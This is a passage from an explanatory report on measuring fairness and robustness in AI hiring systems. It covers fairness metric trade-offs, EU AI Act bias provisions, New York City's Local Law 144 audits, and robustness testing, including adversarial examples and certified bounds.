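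Alexandra Chouldechova published the formula in 2017 in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result for systems that give scores, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated in each group, that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or prediction is perfect.

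The work grew out of an argument about COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had marked Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The software's maker replied that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings could be true because the recorded rate of reoffending differed between the groups.

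### How much the conflict matters

Exact equality is hard to meet, so a regulator could accept approximate equality. If precision and recall match, the ratio of the two false positive rates equals the ratio of the groups' odds of being qualified, p / (1 − p). With 20% qualified in one group and 19% in the other, that might mean false positive rates of 12.0% and 11.3%, which few people would call unfair. But Kleinberg and his colleagues showed that approximately meeting all their conditions requires groups that are nearly alike or prediction that is nearly perfect, so a tolerance helps most where the conflict was already small.

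Even a larger conflict may do little harm. In the top row of the table above, group B's false positive rate is about four points lower than group A's. At that rate, 170 unqualified applicants in group B would get about seven fewer interviews than at group A's rate, and they had no strong claim to those interviews. A provider could easily defend accepting this in return for equal recall.

This suggests choosing the measure according to the harm that errors would cause. In a CV screener, the worst harm is probably overlooking a qualified person, which is a reason to use recall. A system that flags benefit claims for fraud mostly harms people it wrongly accuses, so the false positive rate matters more. Precision matters when people act on what they learn about a group. If recruiters notice that recommended applicants from group B are weaker on average, they may start to discount recommendations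 for that group.

This approach doesn't settle every case, because different people suffer different harms from the same system. It also relies on the reference answers. If the panel of recruiters failed to recognise about 12 qualified people in group B, that group really has about 42, or 21%, the same share as group A. The conflict between the error measures would then come from the panel's prejudice. Someone who suspects this has reason to compare selection rates, which don't depend on the panel. But if the groups really differ, equal selection rates can require the screener to make mistakes. To match group A's rate, it would have to recommend 54 people from group B, and with only 30 qualified, its precision for that group could not exceed 56%.

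A provider that finds a gap can't always close it by lowering the cut-off score for group B. This would raise that group's recall, but it would also treat applicants differently because of their group, and EU law allows such positive action only within limits. Improving the training data for group B or removing a CV feature that causes errors is legally safer but usually slower.

### What thirty people can show

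The gap in recall between groups A and B is almost 12 points, but group B's figure comes from only 30 qualified people. The Wilson method, which suits small groups, gives a 95% interval for group B's recall of about 52% to 83%, so the screener could be missing almost half the qualified people in that group. Group A's recall of 81.8% also lies inside that range. An interval for the gap runs from about 3 points in group B's favour to 30 points in group A's, so the test can't rule out that the screener has the same recall for both groups.

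If true recall is near 80%, a provider needs about 246 qualified people to estimate it to within five points either way. Since 15% of group B is qualified, that takes about 1,640 applicants from group B alone. If recall is 70%, the provider needs 323 qualified people, or about 2,150 applicants. Measuring the gap in recall between the two groups to the same precision takes around 490 qualified people in each group if recall is near 80% in both, because both groups' figures are uncertain.

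If group B makes up a fifth of all applicants, a random sample would need 8,200 people to include 1,640 from group B, and the panel would have to read all 8,200 applications. The provider can reduce that work by including a larger share of people from group B in the test set. The results for each group remain valid, but the provider must weight the groups by their real shares before reporting an overall figure.

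Some employers and some groups will never supply enough qualified people for a precise estimate of recall. In that case, the file should report the estimate, its interval and the number of qualified people it is based on. For this screener, it is true both that recall for group B is 70% and that there is no significant difference between groups, but either statement alone would mislead an inspector.

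### Groups within groups

Even when a test set has plenty of people with every combination of characteristics, reporting results for one characteristic at a time can hide a problem. Suppose a larger test contains 400 qualified people, 100 in each of four groups:

| Recall in an invented test | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Group B | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 80% |

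The screener has the same recall for men and women, and for groups A and B. Yet it misses 30% of the qualified women in group B and 10% of the qualified men in that group. The provider will see this difference only if it measures recall for each combination of sex and group.

With fewer people, measuring subgroups soon becomes impractical. If the provider splits group B in the original example by two sexes and four age bands, it gets eight subgroups with an average of fewer than four qualified people each. If the screener finds three of the four qualified people in a subgroup, its recall is 75%, with an interval from about 30% to 95%. Measuring recall to within five percentage points in all eight subgroups would take more than 13,000 applicants from group B, even if every subgroup had the same share of qualified people.

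Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a provider tests 40 independent subgroups for a gap at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect two false alarms even if the screener treats everyone alike, and the chance of at least one is 87%. A stricter threshold for each comparison reduces the false alarms but makes real gaps in small groups easier to miss. Providers can instead estimate all the subgroups in one statistical model, which makes the estimates for small subgroups more stable by pulling them towards the average, but this can also hide the unusual result they were looking for.

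A provider therefore has to decide in advance which combinations matter, and it needs a reason for each. Women returning to work after having children would be an obvious choice for a CV screener that uses gaps in employment.

### Permission to use sensitive data

A provider can calculate these measures only if it knows who belongs to which group. Removing ethnic origin from the data prevents the provider from noticing when a model treats ethnic groups differently, but the model can still do so, because names, addresses, schools and languages carry much of the same information.

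EU data protection law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a provider can compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules. Comparing ethnic groups, or disabled people with others, requires a specific legal ground.

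*Article 4a* of the AI Act, which the 2026 amendment added, supplies one. It lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Several conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
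- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its data protection records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

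A provider that wants to measure recall should be able to meet the condition about synthetic data, because invented CVs can show whether changing a name changes the score, but not how many real qualified people in group B the screener overlooks.

The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, as Orrick notes. It now extends, under the same safeguards, to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Parliament and Council give the example of tools that assess applications for public permits, where bias could keep some groups from getting services. They also wanted providers to be able to use the permission while preparing for the high-risk rules, so a recruitment company does not have to wait until December 2027.

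Article 4a does not require deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. An employer may test its screener on its own applicants but does not have to, and one worried about lawsuits may prefer not to know. Providers of high-risk systems have less choice, because Article 10 requires them to examine their data for bias.

The ban on access by other parties creates a practical difficulty, because the employer often has the applicants while the provider has the model, and the employer apparently can't send the provider a list of applicants' ethnic origins. The employer could run the comparison itself and pass on only the totals for each group. That would protect applicants better, but only works if the employer has somebody who can do the analysis.

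Legal permission doesn't guarantee that the data exist, either. Many employers never ask about ethnic origin, and applicants may reasonably refuse to tell a company that is deciding whether to hire them. If 60% answer a voluntary question, the data will cover only about 18 of group B's 30 qualified people. People who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer, so those missing from the data may not be a random sample.

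### What guessing costs

Some testers guess people's groups from proxies such as names and postcodes. Suppose this method correctly identifies 80% of group B and wrongly assigns 10% of group A to group B. It then labels 177 of the 200 qualified applicants correctly, or 88.5%.

But of the 41 people the proxy labels as group B, 24 belong there and 17 are from group A. If the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the screener's decisions, recall is about 75% for these 41 people and about 81% for the 159 it labels as group A. The measured gap is then 6.4 points, just over half the 11.8-point gap found with the true labels, even though the proxy is fairly good.

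The provider can correct for this if it knows the proxy's error rates. If the mistakes are random, the gap shrinks by a factor equal to the difference between the shares of each labelled group that truly belong to group B. Here those shares are 59% of the people labelled B and 4% of those labelled A, so the factor is 0.55, and dividing the measured gap of 6.4 by 0.55 gives the original gap. But to learn the error rates, the provider still needs some sensitive data, because it must know the true group of at least a sample of people. The correction also makes the estimate of the gap more uncertain.

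If a proxy's mistakes aren't random, they can make the measured gap too large or too small. Suppose the screener marks down unfamiliar surnames. People in group B with familiar surnames will then do better than the rest of their group, but a name-based proxy will miss them, so it may overstate the gap. Proxies don't avoid the legal problem either, because a recorded guess at somebody's ethnic origin is probably sensitive data too. A file that reports group results should state whether people gave their own group or a program guessed it.

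### The draft European standard

The technical standard prEN 18283 is meant to turn Article 10's duties on bias into working instructions. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* explains that the Commission requested it to support the rules on data governance, and that a working draft circulated in March 2026. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the draft standard on dataset quality, prEN 18284, cites prEN 18283 as a normative reference, so a provider that follows the dataset standard will need the bias standard too.

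The draft opened for public comment in October 2026, and DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) lists an edition dated November. The draft's official scope covers bias in the data used to build or assess a system, bias from the design of the algorithm, and bias that is unwanted by the provider and deployer "according to their specification". Taken alone, that last phrase would let companies decide which biases count.

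Napolitano's article describes further contents of the draft, all of which could change before publication. Providers would have to identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. These include sex, ethnic origin, disability and age, but also language, property and social origin, which providers rarely record. Providers would choose and justify a metric for each risk, and would set their error tolerances before testing. The draft notes that no system can do best on all the metrics at once. The results would go into a "bias profile" in the technical documentation.

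In a profile for the CV screener, the provider might list the risk that qualified people in group B are overlooked, choose recall as the metric because the main harm is losing the chance of a job, and set a tolerance of ten points. (The ten-point figure is invented, and the profile's exact form may change.) The provider would then report the gap of almost 12 points and explain what it did about it. An inspector could disagree with the choice of recall but would know that the provider made it before seeing the results.

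According to Napolitano, the draft's tests also require the provider to show that a system is acceptable. This makes a large difference for small groups. If an authority had to prove that the gap exceeds ten points, the screener would pass, because 30 qualified people are too few to prove it. Bad systems could then pass because their test sets were small. If the provider has to prove that the gap is below ten points, the same lack of data counts against the provider.

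The burden on the provider could be heavy. Suppose a better screener had a measured recall of 80% in both groups. With 30 qualified people in group B, the provider could say with 95% confidence only that the gap is under about 13 points. To get below 10 points, it would need roughly 60 qualified people in group B, which means about 400 applicants from that group, and more in case the sample showed a gap by chance. Providers will be tempted to set wide tolerances instead, so their reasons for choosing the tolerance may matter as much as their reasons for choosing the metric.

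Napolitano reports that testing would be mandatory for a system's data and outputs but only recommended for its real-world outcomes. A screener could therefore meet its tolerances in the provider's test while an employer using it hires almost nobody from group B, for instance because recruiters overrule its recommendations. Outcomes depend partly on the deployer, which is a reason not to blame the provider for all of them, but they are what applicants experience.

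Napolitano also objects that applicants have no right to learn in advance which idea of fairness a provider chose or how much bias it considered acceptable. Providers disclose the bias profile only to authorities, although equality bodies can obtain it. Mittelstadt's (2024) guide for these bodies, *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, explains that they can ask a market surveillance authority to have the system tested if the documentation is not enough. However, they need to know which system to ask about, and rejected applicants often don't know this themselves.

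Before the draft appeared, Davis and Schmidt (2025) doubted in *Standardised bias?* that a standards committee could handle bias well, fearing that its text would be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems. They also shared the doubts about whether such a committee should settle moral questions at all. Judging by Napolitano's description, the committee has mostly avoided settling them. It tells providers to choose a measure and a tolerance and to give reasons. This is useful guidance on procedure, but a provider that tolerates a gap of 15 points and one that tolerates five could both follow it.

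The public comments may come too late to change the first edition. CEN-CENELEC decided in 2025 that its most delayed drafts could skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well, and that comments would be left for the next version. If that decision applies to the bias standard, providers could be preparing for December 2027 with an edition very close to the draft now open for comment.

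## New York City's published bias audits

Under the EU AI Act, figures on how a hiring tool treats different groups go into a file that rejected applicants can't read. New York City requires employers to publish some of these figures. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, long enough for researchers and state auditors to study what employers do.

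### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank, classify or recommend people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. It covers early screening as well as the final choice. It doesn't cover software that searches a CV database for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied.

Coverage also depends on how much the employer relies on the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool is covered only if the employer uses its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. If two employers buy the same CV screener, the law applies to one that interviews exactly the people it recommends, but not to one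 that treats its score as one of four equally weighted criteria.

The employer must make sure that an audit takes place. The vendor has no such duty but may arrange an audit for its customers, according to DCWP's list of questions and answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The auditor must not have helped develop the tool or hold a financial stake in the vendor or the employer. The city does not license auditors.

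The employer then posts a summary in the jobs section of its website, giving the date of the audit, the source of the data, the date the employer started using the tool, and the results for each group. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the employer need not offer one.

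### The impact ratio

For a tool that gives yes/no answers, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. For the CV screener, group B's impact ratio is 0.65 (17.5% divided by 26.9%), and group A's is 1.

The auditor does this for the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, so a full audit has 23 ratios. Including the combinations is a strength of the law.

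American employers usually compare such ratios with 0.8. Under federal guidelines on employee selection, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb for deciding where to investigate more closely. The city law does not require employers to meet it, and DCWP confirms that a bad result does not oblige them to take any particular action under this law. An employer could publish the 0.65 and keep using the screener, though other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

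Many tools give scores instead of yes/no answers. For these, the auditor divides each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample, by the highest group's scoring rate. Suppose 410 of the 800 people in group A (51.3%) and 90 of the 200 in group B (45%) score above the median. Group B's impact ratio is then 0.88. The same screener looks fine by this measure but poor when the auditor counts recommendations, because it recommends only the top quarter of applicants and a smaller share of group B reaches that quarter. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the use of the median for this reason, since employers set their own cut-offs.

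A ratio of selection rates can also understate a disparity when a tool rejects few people. If the tool passes 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.84, but members of the second group are four times as likely to be rejected.

### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio does not show whether the recommendations were right. Even a perfect screener would have an impact ratio of 0.71, below four-fifths, because a smaller share of group B is qualified. The actual screener could reach four-fifths by recommending eight more people from group B, whether they came from the nine qualified people it missed or were all unqualified.

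The audits also leave out age, disability and pregnancy. In 2023, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) reached its first settlement over hiring software, in a case about a system that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit under the city law would not have tested for that.

An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. Because the limit is a percentage, it doesn't reliably separate large samples from small ones. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, a group of 1,900 could go without a ratio. Yet one of the worked examples in DCWP's rule has 168 applicants and includes a ratio for four Pacific Islander men, because they make up 2.4% of the total.

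The rule does not require a margin of error either. For the CV screener, a 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.47 to 0.90, so 1,000 applicants are too few to show whether the ratio is above or below 0.8.

Auditors often don't know an applicant's race or sex. The city forbids guessing it from names or addresses, which avoids errors from wrong guesses but leaves the data incomplete. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

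Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants with no recorded group could affect an audit's results. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x further applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x). The lower limit assumes that the unknown applicants all belong to the group and the tool selected none of them. The upper limit assumes that they all belong to it and the tool selected all of them. With 50 unknown applicants, group B's selection rate could be anywhere from 14% to 34%, and its impact ratio from 0.52 to 1.27. In the published audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under these assumptions. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resemble the applicants whose group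 is known, the figure falls to 28%.

### Other employers' data

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning results from real use of the tool. The auditor may pool data from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The other employers do not need to have been hiring for similar jobs.

Pooling gives larger samples, but it can hide what happens at one company. Suppose the employer with the 0.65 ratio contributes its 1,000 applicants to a pool and other employers contribute 9,000, with the same proportions of groups A and B. If the other employers select 30% of each group, the pooled rates are 29.7% and 28.8%, and the employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.97. Pooling can also produce a gap that no single employer has, for instance if people in group B apply mostly to companies that select few applicants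 from either group. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit on its website.

Auditors may use test data if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The city has not defined that term or set standards for test data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports used test data. Some auditors had created artificial scores with a random number generator. If the generator ignores group membership, the impact ratios will tend to be close to 1 whatever the real tool does.

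### How many employers publish

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) is the main early study of compliance. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Most of the sample came from lists of employers that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so the study provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

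The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no public audit might not use such software, might use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or might be hiding a bad result, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Some audits were also hard to find. The researchers had located 14 from employers within a month of the law taking effect, while Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported in mid-September 2023 that searches and tips had turned up five companies' results.

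Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, until November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one. The researchers found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year that a tool stays in use.

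The two studies' results could be consistent, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 impact ratios (about 2%) were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio that low in 53% of audits. If every audit had 23 ratios and half the audits had a single low one, about 2% of all ratios would be low.

Some low ratios will occur by chance when groups are small, so the 53% does not mean that half the tools discriminate. In another of the city's worked examples, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate below four-fifths of the white group's, and the rest showed no clear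 pattern.

### How the city enforces the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported that DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP.

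DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement as a result, though their firm sells bias audits and would benefit from it. The city's rule appears unchanged, since DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still linked to the original rule and questions and answers in August 2026.

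### Why there are so few audits

The main reason is probably that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Wright and colleagues wrote to the employers in their sample, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but an employer that would rather not publish an audit can describe the software as having slightly less weight in its decisions, and nobody outside the company can easily check.

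Employers also have a reason to use that freedom. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.65 would help the people suing. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that took down an audit with low ratios, although it may have stopped using the tool. Some employers publish unfavourable results anyway, as half of the later audits contain low ratios.

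Enforcement depends on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published their study. DCWP asks applicants who complain to give the tool's name and type, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know. The misrouted calls also made it harder to complain, but repairing the hotline won't help applicants who don't know that an employer used a tool to assess them.

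Changes in federal policy may show how much the fear of lawsuits matters. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC has removed its 2023 advice that employers check AI tools for adverse impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. More audits should now appear if employers were withholding them mainly because they feared federal investigators, but little will change if they feared private lawsuits, which remain possible.

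The city's rule also uses the racial and ethnic categories from the EEO-1, a federal form on which large employers report the make-up of their workforce. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the form, and on 8 December it voted 2–1 to end the reporting, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). The city can keep using the same categories, but it may have to write them into its own rule.

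### What the law has achieved, and what a better one could do

Wright and colleagues criticise the law but also argue that it makes employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. The law has also created a market for auditors and given researchers data they would not otherwise have had. Whether it has reduced discrimination is unknown. Employers that give up the software go back to human screeners, who may be more biased. The law does not require anyone to publish the selection rates of human screeners.

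Legislators could fix many of the law's faults. Wright and colleagues would apply it to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Both teams want a central public collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues would also require employers to keep old audits online, since some replaced them with new ones at the same web address. They would have auditors measure gaps across the whole range of scores. The law could also require employers to report their own results separately from pooled ones.

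Other problems would remain under any law of this kind. Applicants can refuse to state their ethnicity, small groups produce uncertain figures, and auditors can't calculate recall from hiring records alone. Publication also gives employers with the worst results the strongest reason to avoid an audit. The EU's confidential file reduces that incentive, but applicants can't see the results.

Wright and colleagues suggest that an improved law could set a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. This would give the results consequences, but a minimum of 0.8 would fail the perfect screener in the worked example and pass one that added eight unqualified people from group B. They also discuss a safe harbour, which would protect employers from liability over the audits they publish. More employers would probably publish audits, but rejected applicants might lose the ability to use them in court,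 depending on how legislators wrote the safe harbour.

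## Robustness: of what, to what, and how it is tested

Accuracy and bias figures describe how a system performed on the cases and under the conditions of one test. Robustness is how far that performance holds up elsewhere. A CV screener might find 80% of qualified applicants in the provider's test but far fewer for an employer whose applicants photograph their CVs with a phone. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but doesn't list the changes they must withstand.

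### What a complete claim contains

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A provider has to name the aspect of performance that should stay stable ("robustness of what") and the changes it should withstand ("robustness to what"). The provider also has to set a tolerance for how much performance may vary, because few systems perform exactly the same after a change. An international technical report that the EU has adopted describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no provider could test.

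Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, put these elements into a formula. In slightly simpler notation, a system is robust if

d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every change m in D

Here T is whatever should stay stable, Tₘ is T after the change m, D is the set of changes, d measures the difference, and α is the tolerance. A provider could claim, for example, that converting a CV from PDF to Word changes at most 2% of the screener's decisions. An inspector can check that claim, but not "Our screener is robust to formatting", which doesn't specify what stays stable or how much it may vary.

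The tolerance can't be zero for every small change. Suppose someone improves an unqualified applicant's CV one line at a time until it describes a qualified person. If the screener rejects the original and recommends the final version, its decision must switch at some line. More generally, Hornischer (2026) proves in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that if small steps connect all possible inputs, a system that gives the same answer within a fixed margin around every input must give the same answer to all of them. A useful screener can therefore be stable for a stated share of applicants, or by a margin that differs between applicants, but not by one fixed margin for everyone.

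### Forty changed decisions

Suppose the provider saves the 1,000 test CVs in a different format and runs the screener again. Forty decisions change, 20 from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. Accuracy is 87% both times, so the provider could truthfully report stable accuracy even though the file format changed the result for 40 people.

Other metrics may or may not reveal the problem:

| Invented results for 1,000 CVs | Original format | New format, if recall suffers | New format, if changes cancel out |
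|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 160 | 140 | 160 |
| False positives | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| False negatives | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| True negatives | 710 | 730 | 710 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Recall | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Changed decisions | – | 40 | 40 |

In the middle column, the screener misses 20 more qualified people and correctly rejects 20 more unqualified ones. In the last column, ten qualified people gain a recommendation and ten lose one, and the same happens among the unqualified. These changes leave every total the same, so metrics based on those totals cannot detect them. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* makes a related criticism of current practice, which mostly measures robustness by performance figures such as accuracy.

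The provider should therefore also report the share of decisions that change, here 4%, and break it down by group. If 16 of the 40 people belong to group B, the share is 8% in that group and 3% in group A. Some of the changes may not be caused by the format, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. Running the unchanged CVs twice would show how many decisions change for that reason.

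Testing the same CVs in both formats also gives a more precise comparison. With 40 changed decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is about 1.2 percentage points either way. If the provider had used a separate sample of 1,000 CVs for each format, it would be about 2.9 points.

### Which changes matter

No provider can test every change, so it has to choose which ones to test. Tamponi and colleagues propose basing the choice on the system's use, its data and the type of model.

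A system's use determines which changes are likely and which would do harm. Freiesleben and Grote point out that deliberate manipulation is a serious danger for a self-driving car but irrelevant to an epidemiologist estimating the spread of a virus. A CV screener for warehouse jobs will receive more short CVs, phone photographs and applications in a second language than one for law graduates. The use also determines which metric should stay stable, which for the CV screener is probably recall.

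The changes testers make depend on the type of data. Testers can blur a photograph or add fog to it, and in a text they can misspell a word, replace it with a synonym or rewrite a whole sentence.

The type of model affects which of these changes cause errors. In the recruitment systems that Punzi and colleagues describe, software extracts the text of a CV, converts it into numbers that represent its content, scores it against the job description and ranks the applicants. A two-column layout can cause extraction errors, such as attaching the dates of one job to another, which a better scoring model may not be able to fix. A simple screener that counts matching keywords could overlook a "registered nurse" when the job description says "RN". A language model would probably recognise that the two terms mean the same thing but might be swayed by a confident writing style. Testing each step separately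 helps the provider find where an error arises.

Even similar systems can need different robustness tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the kidney cancer study, researchers altered images using six methods designed to mislead the network, each at three strengths. In the tuberculosis study, another team trained the network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams compared the AUROC before and after the change, so their results could look alike in a technical file. But a network that withstands manipulated images may still fail on patients from another country, and vice versa.

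### Corruption and noise

The simplest robustness tests imitate ordinary damage to the input. The provider takes its test set, applies a change such as blur, misspellings or a low-quality scan, and measures performance at several levels of severity. It can often reuse the reference answers because, for example, a poor scan of an application does not change whether the applicant is qualified. In metamorphic testing, testers apply changes that have a known effect on the right answer. They can then find errors in unlabelled cases by checking whether the output changes as it should.

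Testers have to make sure that a change to the input doesn't change the correct answer. If they remove half a page to imitate a faulty scan, the missing half may contain the applicant's only relevant qualification. A recruiter would then reject the CV too, and the test would count the system's reasonable decision as a failure.

Freiesleben and Grote describe a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had performed as well as certified ophthalmologists. In clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many images because the lighting was poor. A provider could leave such cases out and still report excellent accuracy on the rest, much like the sepsis tests that excluded patients without a blood count. The file should state how many cases the system couldn't process and what happened to those people.

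The provider should also report results for damaged inputs separately, as it would for a small group of applicants. If 20 of the 200 qualified applicants send scans and the screener finds only 10 of those 20, its overall recall can still be 80%.

### New places and later years

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it receives in use. The mix of cases may change even though each case is normal, whereas blurring an image changes only that one case.

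Shifts between places can expose shortcuts, which are patterns that help a model on its training data but have little to do with the task. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model for diagnosing pneumonia that relied partly on hooks visible at the edges of X-ray images. If the hooks are more common in one hospital's pneumonia cases, the model will do well on a random test set from that hospital, which has the same hooks. To detect the shortcut, the provider can keep all data from one or more hospitals out of training and test the model on that data. For a screener, it could hold out all data from one or more employers.

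A test at one new site is weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next, as the Epic sepsis model's uneven results in four health systems showed. The provider should report each site's result and describe how the sites differ, because an average would be of little use to a hospital that resembles only the site where the model performed worst.

To test for shifts over time, the provider can train the system on older data and test it on newer data. If a screener trained on applications up to 2023 loses five points of recall on those from 2025, it will probably need regular retraining. But this test only covers changes that have already happened. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model built on 2020 data to predict COVID-19 from symptoms. By the end of 2022 the virus had mutated, and loss of smell was no longer such a clear sign. No test on the 2020 data could have shown how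 much worse the model would become.

### Inputs chosen to cause failure

Tests that damage inputs at random may miss the changes that matter most. For many image classifiers, a deliberate search can find a change that is too small for a person to notice but makes the model give a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Such changes rarely occur by chance, so a model can do well under random noise and still be vulnerable to deliberate changes.

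The usual measure is robust accuracy. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define it as the probability that the model classifies a case correctly and gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of it:

robust accuracy = P( f(X) = Y and f(x′) = f(X) for every x′ within ε of X )

X is the original input, Y is the right answer and f is the model. When ε = 0, robust accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy. As ε grows, it can only stay the same or fall.

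The words "for every" make robustness very hard to measure. If a CV has 400 words, each with three possible synonyms, there are about 20 trillion ways to replace exactly five of them. Images allow even more changes, and proving exactly whether a prediction is stable quickly becomes impractical as networks get larger.

Testers use an algorithm to search for a harmful change to each case. If the search finds one, the case is not robust, but a search that is too weak may miss a harmful change that exists. The share of cases in which the search finds none is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

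*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested models on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its results show how much the search matters. One model classified 734 of the unaltered images correctly. It still classified 551 of them correctly after a common search method, but only 501 after a stronger combination of methods. A provider that ran only the weaker search would have reported a robust accuracy of 55.1% when the true figure was at most 50.1%. The ranking of models can change too. One model scored higher than another under the weaker search (48.4% to 46.0%) but lower under the stronger one (42.4% to 43.1%), although the last gap is only seven images.

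A mathematical certificate proves that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer for a particular case. The share of cases that are both correct and certified for the chosen ε is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because some uncertified cases may also be stable. If a provider could certify 350 of those 1,000 images (an invented figure), the true robust accuracy would lie between 35.0% and 50.1%. A technical file should state whether it reports an upper or a lower bound.

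### What a certificate proves

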